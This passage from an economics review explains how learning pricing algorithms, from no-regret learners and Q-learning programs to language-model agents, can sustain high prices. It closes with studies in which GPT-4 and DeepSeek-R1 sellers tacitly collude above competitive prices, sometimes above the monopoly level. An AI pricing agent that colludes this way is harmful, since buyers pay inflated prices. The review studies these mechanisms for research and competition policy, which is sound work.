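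They also extended the theorems to logit demand, provided customers must buy from one of the sellers and are sensitive enough to price. In the baseline logit market, where customers can choose not to buy, the optimiser doesn't need to randomise. If it always charges about 1.63, the learner's best response is about 1.54, and both prices are above the competitive 1.473. The optimiser's profit rises from 0.223 to 0.237 and the learner's from 0.223 to 0.291. The learner gains more, so each seller would prefer its rival to commit to the high price.

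In Bertrand competition, a second learner with no swap regret would end the arrangement, because two such sellers are enough to keep the market price near cost.

### Limits on manipulation

Economists call a player in the optimiser's position a Stackelberg leader, meaning a player who commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, before the other player responds. The most the leader can earn this way is the Stackelberg value, which is $1/e$ in the Bertrand example.

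Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimiser can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any learner with low external regret, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The optimiser does this by repeating its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly to break ties between the learner's best responses. They also proved that the optimiser can earn no more than this value against a learner with no swap regret. Each action such a learner plays is a best response to the optimiser's average behaviour in the rounds where it is played, so the optimiser could have earned the same in those rounds by committing to that behaviour.

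Weaker learners can lose more. Here is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the optimiser choosing the row and its payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is zero. It profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. Suppose instead that the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a mean-based learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

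1. After the first 500 rounds, Left has a total of 50, Right 0 and Middle −500. The learner has been playing Left.
2. Bottom then reduces Left's total by 1 a round. After 50 more rounds the total is zero, and the learner switches to Right.
3. The optimiser earns 2 in each of the remaining 450 rounds. Middle would now be the learner's best response, but its total doesn't recover to zero until the very end.

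The optimiser averages 0.9 a round. The learner has no external regret, because its total payoff is zero and no fixed action would have earned more. However, it would have gained 450 by playing Middle whenever it played Right. A learner with no swap regret would detect this soon after switching to Right.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that this protection requires low swap regret. An optimiser facing any algorithm without low swap regret can beat its own Stackelberg value by a lasting margin in some game, although that game may need a very large number of actions.

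Low swap regret may take a long time to protect a learner. In an example from Hartline, the learner gains only $\varepsilon$ by switching to the action that leaves the optimiser with nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 a round lets the optimiser earn 0.5, although its Stackelberg value is zero. The optimiser's guarantee also weakens when it faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the optimiser earns less than its Stackelberg value.

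None of these limits protect buyers. In the Bertrand market, a learner with no swap regret stops its rival from earning more than $1/e$, but buyers still pay 0.74 for a good that costs nothing to make.

### Choosing an algorithm

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also considered sellers who choose their algorithms at the same time. They proved that a learner with no swap regret and an optimiser that repeats its best fixed distribution form an approximate Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. Neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to another algorithm, even one that makes threats. The learner already finds the best reply to an unchanging distribution, which is a fixed price, and the optimiser is bound by Deng and colleagues' limit.

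Suppose each Bertrand seller chooses between a learner with no swap regret and a program that posts the tilted distribution. Their approximate profits per round are:

| | Rival learns | Rival posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Learn** | 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| **Post** | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Like the market-division game, this game has two equilibria in which the sellers make opposite choices. A seller unsure of its rival's choice should post prices unless it is at least 84% confident that the rival will post them too. A rule requiring every seller to use a competitive learning algorithm would therefore be hard to sustain without enforcement, because each seller would gain by being the only one to break it.

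Studies of other algorithms give mixed evidence on whether independent firms would choose collusive software. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), designers choose the settings of their learning algorithms. The only equilibrium is symmetric, but the highly collusive combinations on the frontier of what the designers can jointly earn are all asymmetric, so high prices in that model would point to coordination between the designers. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) finds more scope for collusion. When sellers had equal costs, each type of algorithm tested had at least one equilibrium among its pricing strategies that produced a collusive outcome. Frick cites den Boer and co-authors, who doubt that Q-learning would be a stable choice because a rival might be able to exploit it during training.

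### Owners who mislead their own agents

A firm can also commit itself through what it tells its software. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), each bidder reports a value for the item to a learning agent, which then bids in a long series of auctions. In a second-price auction the winner pays the other bid, so bidders who act for themselves have no reason to misstate their values, but bidders who use multiplicative-weights agents do. When the values are 1 and 0.5, the high-value agent soon wins every auction. The other agent then loses with any bid up to 0.5, so nothing pushes its bids up to that level, and the average price is only about 0.27. A bidder with a true value of 0.4 who faces a rival with 0.5 would always lose if it reported truthfully. If it reports 1 instead, it wins and makes about 0.13 per auction.

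In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, Kolumbus and Nisan found that bidders do best to report their true values to their mean-based agents, at least when bidding settles down. But with two advertising slots, one getting half as many clicks as the other, misreporting can be very costly to the auctioneer. When the bidders value clicks equally and report truthfully, the auctioneer keeps 31% of the total value. If each bidder instead chooses its best report given the other's, one exaggerates its value as much as possible, the other understates its value, and the auctioneer keeps 11%.

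Misreporting can also help buyers. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers two Cournot sellers with a unit cost of 1/2 and a price of $1-q_1-q_2$. With truthful reports, each earns 1/36. One owner can raise its profit to 1/32 by reporting a cost of 3/8, which makes its agent produce more and the rival's agent produce less. But the other owner has the same incentive. In equilibrium both report 2/5, each earns 1/50, and the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5.

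When sellers choose prices, an owner instead gains by overstating its cost, because it wants its rival to expect high prices. If one owner in the baseline logit market reports a cost of about 1.23 instead of 1, the agents settle at the same prices as before, 1.63 and 1.54. If both owners choose their best reports, each reports about 1.19 and both agents charge about 1.64. Each owner then earns 0.286, more than half of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. Both agents can be calibrated and have no swap regret, given the costs they received. The convergence theorem still applies, but to a game with the wrong costs. A regulator who inferred costs from prices could mistake these sellers for competitive ones with higher costs.

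### Markets with humans and AI agents

Many markets will have some sellers who set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a Bertrand market in which $N$ AI agents start in an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly one that uses threats to keep the price at 1. One or more humans then take over from their agents and play any strategy with low external regret.

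Suppose ten agents share the monopoly profit, so each earns 0.1. In equilibrium, no seller can gain by switching strategy, so a human who takes over can earn at most about 0.1. The same reasoning that limited the optimiser's profit then limits the average market price to $0.1\,(1+\ln 10)$, or 0.33. More generally, one human reduces the price to the order of $(1+\ln N)/N$:

| Sellers | Price after one human takes over |
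|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.10 |

Collina and colleagues built equilibria that reach these prices, so one human seller doesn't always restore competition. The two-seller figure is higher than the earlier 0.74 because the remaining agent is no longer maximising its own profit but carrying out a threat it had committed to.

The general theorem assumes that the human replaces an agent from the less profitable half of the market, and its upper bound can be somewhat higher than the figures in the table. If the human instead replaces the most profitable seller, the price can stay near 1. With $M \ge 2$ humans, the price is at most $M/e^{M-1}$, regardless of whom they replace or what the agents do. This is the same limit as in a market with only $M$ sellers, all with low external regret. If the humans had low swap regret, two of them would be enough to bring the price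 close to cost.

After a human takes over from an agent, the price can still stay near 1, however many sellers there are, if the remaining agents know who has switched and form a new equilibrium among themselves. The earlier limits depended on threats that kept any seller from profiting by switching, and the agents no longer have to carry out those threats.

How well the theory describes real markets depends on whether people set prices like low-regret learners. The laboratory studies that Collina and colleagues cite fit the theory only loosely. In two of them, prices rose as more sellers used AI agents, but in a third, markets with both humans and AI agents could have lower prices than markets with only humans.

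### Does collusion require threats?

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, and Calvano and colleagues defend the narrow definition of collusion, which requires reward and punishment. Their best argument is that high prices without reward and punishment come from mistakes, which tend not to last. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* supports this view. It found that high prices among memoryless algorithms become unlikely in many markets once sellers stop updating at the same moment. A definition based on punishment also gives the law something specific to prohibit. Investigators can test how a program responds to a rival's price cut, whereas a ban on programs that post high prices whatever their rivals do would come close to price regulation.

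Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that prices can stay high without threats or mistakes. In their equilibrium, both sellers choose nearly the best algorithm available, so neither is making a mistake. The optimiser ignores its rival's prices, so it cannot punish anyone, and the learner only pursues its own profit. Prices stay high because the optimiser commits itself by deploying its algorithm. A ban on threats would not change this. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), for example, proposes a penalty in an agent's learning rule that removes equilibria sustained by threats, which would not help in a market without them.

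*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives another example of high prices without punishment, in which Q-learning sellers can lock in a high price permanently. It is weaker evidence against the narrow definition, because the market moves away from the high price if even one seller's program ranks another price higher. Harrington and Calvano could reasonably call the high price a mistake.

Defenders of the narrow definition could also argue that the learner does punish. If the optimiser undercuts it, the learner lowers its price. This costs the optimiser more than it gained and is in the learner's own interest, which meets Ivaldi and colleagues' two conditions for retaliation. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that a punishment scheme also has to enforce a prescribed path, and the learner has none. It responds in the same way to any prices its rival posts. If that counted as punishment,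 two learners that compete their prices down to cost would also be punishing each other, and the definition would no longer separate collusion from competition.

The theorem therefore shows that sellers who optimise can keep prices high without threats. The narrow definition of collusion can still help decide whom to prosecute, but it is a poor test of whether buyers are protected from high prices. The learner would pass Hartline's regret test and the optimiser would fail it, so responsibility would fall on the seller whose choice keeps prices high.

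## Simulations of reinforcement-learning sellers

The learners discussed so far evaluate a price by what it earns in the current round. Reinforcement-learning programs can also account for how a price affects later earnings, and in simulated markets they often keep prices far above the competitive level. Some economists think this happens because the programs learn to punish price cuts, while others think the programs fail to discover that cutting prices would be profitable.

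### Why the convergence theorem does not cover Q-learning

Most of these simulations use Q-learning. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied, the program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each of which is the long-run value of charging price $a$ in state $s$. The state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round. After each round the program observes its profit $\pi$ and the new state $s'$, and updates one cell of the table:

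$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. The last term is the program's estimate of its total earnings from the new state onwards. In most rounds a trained program charges the price with the highest estimate for the current state.

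Suppose both sellers in the baseline logit market have been charging 1.78, which earns each of them 0.323 a round. A calibrated seller forecasts that its rival will charge 1.78 again and charges its best response, about 1.61, which earns 0.355. But suppose the rival responds to this cut by charging 1.54 in the next round, as a typical trained program does in the simulations. If both sellers then charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than at 1.78. Even after discounting at 0.95, that loss is more than twice the 0.032 gained from the cut. A Q-learning program trained against such responses therefore gives 1.61 a lower value than 1.78 and keeps its price high.

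Foster and Vohra's theorem does not apply to this program, because a price of 1.78 is not a best response in the current round even if the program predicts its rival's price perfectly. Its record of play therefore need not approach a correlated equilibrium of the stage game.

The program needs both memory and foresight for this. A rival without memory cannot react to a price cut, so the cut would not reduce later profits. Memory alone is not enough, since the domination-avoiding learners of Nisan and Zerah compete even when they have it.

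### The simulations of Calvano and colleagues

Calvano and colleagues gave two sellers 15 possible prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each program remembered one round, so it had 225 possible states and 3,375 cells to fill. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs started with no knowledge of the market except initial estimates equal to the profits they would earn against a rival that priced at random.

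To explore, a program ignores its table and picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in round $t$. In the experiment the researchers examined most closely, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\beta$ is $4\times10^{-6}$, so the probability of a random pick is still 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. They also tried 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with 1,000 runs of each.

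A run counted as finished once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all runs met this test, taking from about 400,000 to several million rounds. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across all the settings, and 85% in the main experiment. In about 64% of the main experiment's runs, each seller settled on a constant price, though often not the same one as the other seller. In the rest, the sellers cycled through two or more price pairs.

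Other changes to the market lowered the profit gain without removing it:

| Change from the baseline | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost halved | 76% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| A second seller that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

With three sellers, the table of estimates grows to around 50,000 cells, so the same amount of exploration covers it less well. The three-seller figure rose to about 75% with more exploration.

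In a test of what kept prices high, one of two trained programs was forced to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, it typically went down to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The first program also stayed below 1.78 in that round. After a small cut it lowered its price further, which makes sense only as a response to coming retaliation. Both programs then raised their prices over several rounds, and in most cases they returned to their original prices after five to seven. The forced cut left the seller worse off in more than 95% of cases and reduced its discounted profits by 3–4% on average.

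The programs never learned to retaliate forever. They explored at random so often that one of them would soon have set off a permanent price war by accident. Only strategies that eventually stopped retaliating could keep prices high.

Punishment requires sellers to remember past prices and value future profits, so Calvano and colleagues also tested programs without memory and programs with low discount factors. Without memory, profit gains were modest, slightly above what the coarse price grid alone would produce. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, compared with about 12% from pricing one step above the competitive price. The profit gain rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, which theory doesn't predict. The researchers suspect that a lower discount factor also makes the programs overwrite old information faster, which disrupts learning.

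### High prices without punishment

In other simulations, sellers that cannot punish still charge high prices. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning sellers that choose quantities produce less than in the Nash equilibrium. As Calvano and colleagues point out, these sellers restricted output even more when they had no memory and placed no weight on future profits.

**Uncorrected estimates.** *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates Bertrand sellers with a unit cost of 2, buyers who pay up to 10, and 100 possible prices. The sellers are programs that have no memory and count only current profit. Each starts with a random profit estimate between 10 and 20 for every price, more than it could earn, and always charges the price with the highest estimate. Its estimates fall when profits are lower than estimated, so it moves on to other prices without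 exploring at random.

The competitive price in this market is 2.03 or 2.13. Over 1,000 runs, the median final price was 8.39 and the lowest was 4.65. In one run, both sellers settled on 8.89, where they shared the market and earned about 3.45 each. Either could have earned 6.79 by charging 8.79. But a seller may have tried 8.79 earlier, when its rival charged less, and sold nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such failure would cut its estimate of the profit at 8.79 by a tenth, so 14 failures would take the estimate from 15 to below 3.45. The seller would then never charge 8.79 again, and the estimate would stay wrong because the seller updates only the estimate for the price it charges.

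Prices fall if sellers also learn about the prices they did not charge. Asker and colleagues let each seller calculate what every price would have earned against its rival's actual price, and all runs reached the competitive price within about 115 rounds. This requires the seller to observe its rival's price and know the demand curve. Knowing only that demand falls as the price rises also lowered prices a lot. A seller that sells nothing at one price can lower its estimate of what every higher price would earn, so it soon tries lower prices.

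More competitors had a similar effect, even when the sellers learned only from the prices they charged:

| Sellers | Median final price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.39 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.84 | 71.5% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 19.9% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.1% |

When Asker and colleagues gave the sellers memory and foresight, full feedback still lowered prices substantially but no longer to the competitive level. They concluded that punishment explains some of the remaining gap, but that a significant part has other causes.

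**Estimates that move together.** Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. They replaced the random learning process with a smooth approximation in continuous time, so they could prove results instead of relying on simulations. The mechanism is easiest to see in a market with two prices. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, give the payoffs when sellers in the baseline logit market can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price:

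| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.925** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Charge 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

Suppose both sellers are charging the high price, and each occasionally tries the low one at random.

1. The low price earns 0.368 in these trials, so its estimate eventually overtakes the high price's 0.338, and one seller switches.
2. The other seller now earns only 0.118 at the high price. It soon switches too.
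3. Both earn 0.223, and their estimates for the low price fall. They rarely try the high price, so their estimates for it hardly change and remain above 0.223.
4. When the low price's estimate falls below the old estimate for the high price, each seller goes back to the high price. If they do so at nearly the same time, it earns 0.338 again and the cycle restarts.

The sellers explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each one's profit depends on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They proved that it can also sustain high prices in the Bertrand market of Asker and colleagues, and can lead advertisers in online auctions to divide keywords among themselves. The coupling disappears if the program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, because the estimate for the high price then no longer persists after the evidence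 for it has gone.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) notes that the proof covers sellers who explore at the same moderate rate, and uses simulations to study unequal rates. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) argues that smooth approximations of this kind miss the recurring random swings seen in simulations. The approximation may therefore identify a cause of high prices without predicting how they change over time.

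Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers that use the UCB algorithm. Identical copies of UCB can end up testing the same prices in the same rounds. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, these coordinated experiments sustain the high prices in Hansen, Misra and Pai's model. Asker and colleagues describe the result as demand appearing less sensitive to price than it is. If so, prices should fall when sellers experiment at different times, for instance because random variation in sales makes their records diverge. In Banchio and Mantegazza's own model, however, the experiments are already random and independent, so separating them does not remove every kind of correlation.

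According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin suggest that too little exploration causes some of these "seemingly collusive outcomes". The evidence on whether more exploration lowers prices is mixed. When Asker and colleagues added random experiments for twice as long as their sellers had needed to settle, prices fell only slightly. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot and learned slowly. Exploration that never stops works better. Den Boer and colleagues found much less collusion in their two-price market when the programs kept choosing at random in 10% of rounds. They also show mathematically that if this share stays above about 52%, always charging the low price is the only equilibrium, though few firms would want to set half of their prices at random.

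### Learned punishment or faulty learning

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to Asker and colleagues in *Algorithmic Collusion*, tracing the disagreement to how the programs explore. Asker and colleagues' programs work mechanically through prices with inflated estimates, while their own explore at random and, they maintain, learn genuinely collusive strategies. They had earlier found that random exploration brought programs without memory close to competitive prices, which supports this. The amount of exploration may matter as much as its type. The random experiments that Asker and colleagues added lasted roughly 9,000 rounds, compared with hundreds of thousands in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

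Den Boer and colleagues challenge the evidence for punishment itself. With two prices and a one-round memory, each seller has only 16 possible strategies, so they could list every equilibrium. There are three, and in each of them both sellers use the same strategy:

- Always charge the low price.
- Charge the high price until someone cuts, then the low price forever.
- Charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last round, and the low price otherwise. A cut then leads to one round of low prices, after which both go back up.

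Of 1,000 simulations, about 41% ended with both sellers using the forgiving strategy, 2.4% in permanent retaliation, 3.6% with both always charging the low price and 53% outside any equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Much of the high pricing therefore came from strategies that were not collusive equilibria.

They also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Suppose sellers A and B both charge the low price only after a round in which A alone cut. If a researcher forces A to cut, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price. A ends up worse off, which looks like punishment. But A never responds to a cut by B, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.338.

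This example shows that the price pattern after a forced cut does not prove that sellers are in a collusive equilibrium. However, the example doesn't fit the rest of the evidence from the 15-price market. Seller B gives up about 8% of the profit it could have earned. Calvano and colleagues worked out the best possible strategy against each rival and found that their trained programs gave up 0.2% on average. In about half of the runs, both sellers were playing exact best responses along the path of play. If many rivals had ignored price cuts, the average loss would have been much larger. At the prices the sellers were charging, a one-round cut would have raised a seller's profit in that round, and nearly optimal programs keep such prices only if a cut lowers their later profits.

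Learned punishment therefore explains most of the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, while faulty learning explains those in Asker and colleagues' Bertrand market. Other designs can produce a mixture of the two, as Frick's more advanced algorithms did. According to *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Possnig (2023) showed that sellers using another advanced method in a quantity-setting market may converge to a collusive outcome when they can condition on more information.

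### Learning time

Even if the punishment is real, the programs may learn it too slowly to matter. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds on average at mid-range settings, which is about 24 years for a seller that reprices every 15 minutes. Den Boer and colleagues found two reasons for the delay. First, collusive equilibria don't exist while the rival still picks most of its prices at random, because retaliation is then too unreliable to deter a price cut. In their two-price simulations, the forgiving strategy became an equilibrium only after about 12,300 rounds. Second, both sellers then had to try the high price at the same time, several times, before a badly timed experiment undid what they had learned. Ending exploration sooner shortened the delay but left fewer sellers colluding.

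They also calculated that with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after round 165 adds at most 0.1% to its discounted profit, so the extra profit from collusion arrives far too late to add much to that total. The programs earn more than the competitive profit in the first 165 rounds, but only because they choose almost every price at random from a list whose average is 1.70. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 22% less than the competitive profit.

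A discount factor of 0.95 is unrealistic for a seller that reprices often, so the 165-round limit is less damaging than it looks. At that rate, if a round lasts 15 minutes, profits lose half their value in under four hours. But in den Boer and colleagues' simulations, making the programs more patient did not increase collusion. As the discount factor approached one, the share of collusive equilibria in the two-price market fell to zero. The profit gain in the 15-price market also fell, especially with a price list centred on the competitive price.

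A firm might also prefer a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a version of multiplicative weights that needs to know only its own profits and has a guarantee of low external regret. The table gives the row seller's profit gain over the whole discounted stream of profits, including the learning period, with a discount factor of 0.9999:

| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
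|---|---|---|
| **Exp3** | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| **Q-learning** | 0.26 | 0.49 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning, whichever its rival uses, but two firms using Q-learning would each earn more than two using Exp3. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Exp3's advantage almost vanishes at a discount factor of 0.95, when neither algorithm has time to learn much.

Simplifying the game can speed up learning. In Klein's (2021) version, sellers take turns setting prices, and each responds only to its rival's current price. With 15 prices, such a program has 225 cells to fill instead of 3,375. Den Boer and colleagues list Klein's study among those that report collusive behaviour. Calvano and colleagues warn that taking turns may itself make coordination easier, because each seller must keep its price fixed while the other responds. Pricing software can usually change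 a price at any time.

### Programs trained in advance

Firms could also train their programs in a simulated market before using them. Den Boer and colleagues object that a firm cannot learn what its real customers want from a simulation. The programs also learn habits that suit the particular rival they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals and switched off random exploration, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), whom den Boer and colleagues cite, found that collusion broke down when programs moved from training to the market.

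*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, by Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, tested whether pretrained sellers would collude within a realistic time if each owner chose a strategy in its own interest. The researchers trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and sorted them into types by how well each colluded with its training partner and how well it did against an opponent that best-responds to it. A seller's strategy combined a type of policy with a learning rate for adapting to a new rival. The researchers then had sellers that had not trained together play each other for 10,000 rounds, or a little over three months of repricing every 15 minutes, and looked for equilibria in the choice of strategy.

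The sellers still colluded when both had a unit cost of 1. In one equilibrium, both owners chose a policy that colluded well but was easy to exploit, along with a high learning rate that protected it from exploitation, and the profit gain was about 70%. In another, owners randomised between several strategies and the gain was around 50%. Sellers that had trained together achieved gains above 80% with little or no adaptation, so the researchers suggest that unusually quick cooperation could be a sign of prior coordination.

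When one seller's cost was 0.8 instead of 1, collusion no longer persisted. The lower-cost seller chose mostly competitive policies, since it had more to gain by undercutting and less to lose from a price war. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76% with a much larger cost difference, but their sellers had identical learning settings and could not choose different strategies. Collusion also weakened when programs started with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn, and when they had fewer rounds to adapt.

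These results address much of the objection about learning time, at least for sellers with equal costs. They do not address the objection about Exp3, because the owners could choose only among Q-learning strategies. Each owner also knew the other's costs and had trained its program in the market it would later enter, so Den Boer and colleagues' point about unknown customers still applies.

### Simulated traders

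Learning may be faster in financial markets. Calvano and colleagues note that trading programs can interact millions of times within days or even hours, so learning that would take a shop decades might take a trader a week. They caution that their results do not carry over directly, because traders usually have less market power than shops and a model of trading needs a different account of supply and demand. But even a small effect on prices could be very profitable.

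Den Boer and colleagues cite two studies that report collusive behaviour among learning programs acting as dealers, who quote the prices at which they will buy and sell. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes a different risk, based on research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein. In their account, AI speculators with private information could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

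Shops that collude profit by charging buyers higher prices. The speculators would instead profit from investors who react to price movements, and could do so by pushing prices either up or down. A regulator that looked only for prices above the competitive level could therefore miss their collusion.

### From simulations to markets

Simulations are good at establishing causes because researchers can change one feature of a program and keep everything else the same. For example, they can remove its memory, set it to maximize only current profit, or give it the profits that other prices would have earned. They can also read its response to every possible price from its table, which nobody can do with a human manager. Simulations therefore provide strong evidence that software can learn to punish price cuts without being instructed to.

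These simulations do not establish how often this happens in real markets. Firms rarely disclose what their pricing software does, and the simulated sellers are unusually well matched. As den Boer and colleagues point out, the two programs in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment start at the same moment, with the same learning settings and the same list of prices. Setting their initial estimates also requires knowledge of profits that a real firm would not have. When a rival entered and left at random, both sellers played best responses in fewer than 10% of runs, and many price cuts became profitable. The 85% profit gain in the baseline market is therefore weak evidence about the average market, where costs differ, competitors come and go, and firms buy their software from different suppliers.

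## Experiments with language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice before they collude, but a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to written instructions) needs none. A firm can tell it in plain English to maximise profit, show it recent prices and sales, and ask for the next price. Without strong assumptions about the model, no theorem guarantees that it will make calibrated forecasts or have low regret, so researchers have to test whether language models learn as the convergence theorem assumes and whether they keep prices high.

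### Regret in simple games

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models a repeated choice between two actions, each with a loss between 0 and 10. After every round, the model received the losses for both actions and output its probability of choosing each action in the next round. The prompt didn't mention regret. The losses were random in some tests and followed a steady trend or a wave in others.

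No finite experiment can show that average regret goes to zero, so the researchers tested whether total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 and most of the other models usually passed this test, and GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than standard algorithms. Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with powers of 0.52 to 0.68 for the standard algorithms. Playing a hundred times as many rounds would cut average regret by only half at a power of 0.85, but by 90% at a power of 0.5.

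The models also did well against each other in six types of two-player game and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. But GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed two harder tests, in which the researchers could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

- **Noisy alternation.** One action cost between 9 and 10 and the other cost little, and they swapped roles every round. A model that always repeated the action that had just done well would pay about 9.5 a round, roughly twice the cost of sticking to either action.
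- **An adaptive opponent.** After seeing the model's stated probabilities, the opponent charged 10 for the likelier action and nothing for the other. A model that was always certain would lose 10 a round, while the better fixed action would cost at most 5. Low-regret algorithms protect themselves by keeping their probabilities close to even.

Real competitors are rarely this hostile, so these failures matter less for pricing than two other features of the study. Park and colleagues measured external regret, but convergence to correlated equilibrium requires low swap regret. They also told the models the loss that every action would have produced, although a seller usually learns only what its own price earned.

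Park and colleagues suggest that a language model behaves like the follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm under certain assumptions about training data. If language models behaved this way as sellers, their prices should be low, because this algorithm reliably reached the competitive price in Nisan and Zerah's simulations.

Developers could also train models to have low regret. Park and colleagues trained small models with a loss function that penalises regret, and these models had low regret on both of the sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the approach to swap regret.

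How a model receives its history also affects its behaviour. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), agents repeatedly chose routes through congested networks. In one of the two networks, agents with a summary of past rounds moved steadily towards equilibrium, while most agents with the full transcript made little or no progress. Feedback about regret generally helped. Summaries aren't always better, though. On one of Park and colleagues' patterned sequences, GPT-4 had far more regret with summarised losses than with the full list.

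### Forecasting rivals and planning ahead

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) gives conditions under which language-model agents approach a Nash equilibrium. Each agent updates its beliefs about its rival's strategy by Bayes' rule, draws one possible strategy from those beliefs, and responds as if it were the rival's. The proof requires that each agent's initial beliefs do not rule out its rival's actual strategy, and it does not cover games such as rock-paper-scissors.

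The equilibrium that agents approach depends on how far ahead they look. An agent that predicts only its rival's next action and best-responds to it approaches a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which in the baseline logit market means the competitive price. An agent that plans further ahead can sustain equilibria of the repeated game, including tacit collusion. Kang tested both procedures with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games, and the results matched the theory. Agents can therefore avoid what Kang calls "game-theoretic failures" and still collude at buyers' expense.

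It is less clear that models act on their forecasts when nobody imposes such a procedure. Kang cites Yamin and co-authors (2026), who found systematic mismatches between the probabilities models state and the decisions they make. Foster and Vohra's theorem would not apply to such a model, even if its forecasts were well calibrated.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how foresight affects prices. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, and varied the time horizon in its instructions to give more or less weight to future profit. Two short-sighted agents charged approximately the competitive price, while two patient agents charged about 22% more.

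### Two sellers with ordinary instructions

Most firms would instruct a language model to seek long-run profit, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) did in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They placed two GPT-4 agents in the baseline logit market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, along with its own notes from the previous round. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

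The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both included instructions to make long-run profit the top priority and to explore different strategies. The profit prompt also included an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt instead included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher under the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

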